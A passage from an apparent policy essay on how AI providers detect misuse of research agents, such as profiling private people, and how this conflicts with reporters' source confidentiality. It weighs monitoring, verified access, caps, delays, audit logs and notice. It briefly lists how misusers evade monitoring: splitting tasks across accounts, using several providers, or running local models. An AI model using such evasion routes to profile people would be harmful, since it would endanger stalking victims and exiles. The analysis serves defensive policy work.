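Home addresses and minors deserve extra weight because mistakes about them can be especially harmful. A reporter may need an address once, to put an allegation to someone in person. Few stories require a child's school and daily routine, although an investigation into a missing child might. Some methods that Paleka and colleagues' agent used, such as guessing the URLs of unlinked pages, could also be signals of misuse, but security testers guess URLs too.

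Combining signals gives stronger evidence of misuse. In the invented service, the odds that a random user is a misuser are 1 to 9,999. Suppose repeated searches for one private person's home are 100 times as common among misusers as among other users. Only about 1% of the users who make such searches are then misusers. If searches for that person's children are another 50 times as common among misusers, and the two signals are independent, the share rises to 33% among users who make both kinds of search, so two out of three are still innocent. The true share would probably be lower because the signals overlap, as a search for somebody's home often turns up the children as well.

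People who misuse models can also divide the work among accounts, and one Iranian case in Anthropic's report involved 16 accounts. Investigators can link accounts through shared infrastructure. In the Chinese police cases, they found that two operations shared a commercial VPN connection. But a VPN hides a user's location, so an exiled reporter may share a connection with the police officer looking for her.

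### What a reporter's logs contain

Suppose Nora, the invented hydrologist, tells a reporter that her institute has hidden measurements from an unsafe dam. The reporter asks an agent to check who worked on the dam, what Nora's job was and whether she has a grudge against her manager. The reporter never writes that Nora is the source, but anyone who reads the agent's log after the story appears will see that the reporter asked about her three weeks before publication.

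Deleting the conversation may not be enough. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) examines tool-call traces, the records of which tools an agent used and what it sent to them. It shows, with invented users, that ordinary traces can reveal user traits that the task did not state, even to someone who never reads the conversation. The finding concerns users, not their sources, but a trace of the reporter's searches would contain Nora's name in plain text.

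Anthropic's case studies describe users' instructions, templates and targets in detail, and include one user's disclosure that they worked in information security for the Chinese state. Investigators with the same access to a newsroom's account would see its unpublished stories. Companies also share indicators of misuse with each other and with governments, so a wrong suspicion about a reporter could spread beyond the company that first raised it.

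Governments can request the records directly, and Anthropic says that such requests may cover the content of conversations as well as other account records. In January 2021 the Justice Department, trying to find the sources of four New York Times reporters, obtained an order for their email logs from Google, which ran the newspaper's email. Google resisted and wanted the newspaper to know. A gag order then stopped the newspaper's lawyers from telling its editors.

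The Justice Department restricted such demands later that year, but Attorney General Pam Bondi removed many of the restrictions in 2025. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected, saying that strong protections for journalists safeguard the free flow of information. A newsroom can go to court before handing over records it holds itself, but if a provider holds them, the newsroom may not learn of the demand in time to challenge it.

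Private lawsuits create a similar risk. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and covered ordinary accounts, so OpenAI kept chats that reporters thought they had erased. It exempted ChatGPT's enterprise service and customers with zero data retention agreements, under which OpenAI does not store prompts and answers.

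Approved businesses can negotiate that arrangement. Without it, OpenAI keeps data sent through its developer interface for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms let it keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, so it may keep a reporter's notes much longer if they are flagged by mistake. These are general business terms, and a large newsroom can get them more easily than a freelancer with an ordinary subscription.

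Zero retention protects sources, but it removes much of the history that account-level monitoring needs. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't compare it with requests from last month. For more protection, a newsroom can run an open-weight model on its own computers, although the search engines and record services its agent queries may still keep logs.

### Who would vouch for a reporter?

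Verified access gives wider permissions to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Cybersecurity is the obvious model because attackers and defenders can make the same request. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let security workers verify their identity to get fewer refusals on defensive work. Companies could apply for whole teams. Anthropic later opened a similar verification programme.

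A version for journalism is a proposal, and reporters would find it harder to show consent than security testers, who can produce a contract in which a system's owner agrees to the test. A reporter investigating a minister would have no such agreement. OpenAI has warned that its most permissive cyber models may come with restrictions for customers with zero data retention. If it applied the same condition to reporters, they would have to give up confidentiality to get access.

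Employers could certify staff, and journalists' unions already issue press cards. Freelancers could rely on a commissioning editor or on published work, though that excludes beginners. Press-freedom groups could vouch for exiled reporters whose former employers no longer exist or now belong to the government. Citizen investigators are the hardest to verify. Bellingcat's founder began as an unpaid blogger, so a scheme that required an employer would have excluded him. The EU court's broad test is whether someone aims to inform the public, but a provider would have to apply it before there was any work to judge.

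States would have several ways to pass checks on whether someone is a reporter. China's government issues press cards itself, and the staff of its state media do work for real news organisations. Checks on published work are also easy to fool. OpenAI found 53 online articles under the name of a supposed academic expert on Africa, but no credible evidence that he existed. Anthropic's report describes another operation, which the company linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation for a front group that published human rights reports.

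*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents in China, also discusses people who lend their real identity because someone has paid or coerced them. Every check then succeeds but identifies the lender instead of the person using the identity. A security service could coerce a reporter into doing this if the reporter's parents still live in the country.

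A list of verified reporters would be valuable to a hostile government. The Chinese proposal splits the information about who is behind an agent so that private parties cannot uncover it but authorities can still trace it lawfully. This would protect a reporter from a company or a stalker, but an exiled reporter is often hiding from those same authorities. Anyone harmed by an agent would also need the authorities' help to find out who was responsible.

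The least risky version would make verification optional and limit the access it grants. A credential could allow deeper research into a company or an official for one project, then expire. It should not remove the cap on how many private people one user can profile. With the cap in place, a state that obtained ten credentials could run a few more investigations but could not compile a register of its exiles. Reporters without a credential should keep the access everyone has, or the scheme would become a licence to practise journalism.

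### Limits that depend less on identity

A provider can cap volume without judging who is a journalist. If it allowed each account 20 detailed profiles of private individuals a month, an office that ran 3,000 investigations a month would need 150 accounts, which would be expensive to maintain and easier to notice. Most stories would stay below the cap, but a reporter with a large leak might need an exception.

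A delay could help with stalkers who act on impulse. The provider might make an agent wait two days before reporting a private person's current address, which would give the stalker's anger time to fade. The delay would do little against a patient stalker or a government office, and it would hinder a reporter with a deadline that evening.

The agent could record each search in an audit log that the newsroom would store and only the newsroom could read. The provider would keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the log. If Nora complained that a reporter had profiled her family, an independent reviewer could ask for the relevant entries and check them against the fingerprint. The provider would learn nothing about the sources. But a freelancer would be keeping the only log of their own conduct, and a newsroom might refuse to cooperate or lose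 the log in a police raid.

Notifying people that they have been profiled would let them correct mistakes, but it could also warn a minister before a reporter had finished investigating. Delaying the notice until after publication, or for a fixed period, would cause less damage. In some cases no notice should be sent, such as when a woman checks whether a violent former partner has moved nearby, because he would learn that she is looking.

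The last five measures in the table are proposals for use with AI investigations of people.

| Measure | Misuse it could reach | Burden on reporters | Ways it fails | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-level monitoring (in use) | Bulk profiling and persistent stalking on a provider's own service | High if staff can read unpublished work | Split tasks, several providers, local models | Published cases, mostly linked to states; no miss rate |
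| Verified access for reporters (proposal) | Misuse by unverified users, if their limits are stricter | Proof of identity; hardest for freelancers and exiles | State media, cloned organisations, coerced people | Cybersecurity programmes, which face a simpler problem |
| Volume caps (proposal) | Mass profiling | Low for most stories, high for large leaks | Multiple accounts; one target is enough for a stalker | Worked examples only |
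| Delays (proposal) | Impulsive searches for an address | High for urgent stories | Patient users wait | Worked examples only |
| Logs held by newsrooms (proposal) | Abuse by reporters, after a complaint | Record-keeping and secure storage | Uncooperative newsrooms, raids, freelancers without an editor | Worked examples only |
| Notice to the person profiled (proposal) | Secret profiling and uncorrected errors | Very high before publication, lower afterwards | Warns wrongdoers and violent partners; may reach the wrong person | European law requires similar notices, with exemptions for journalism |
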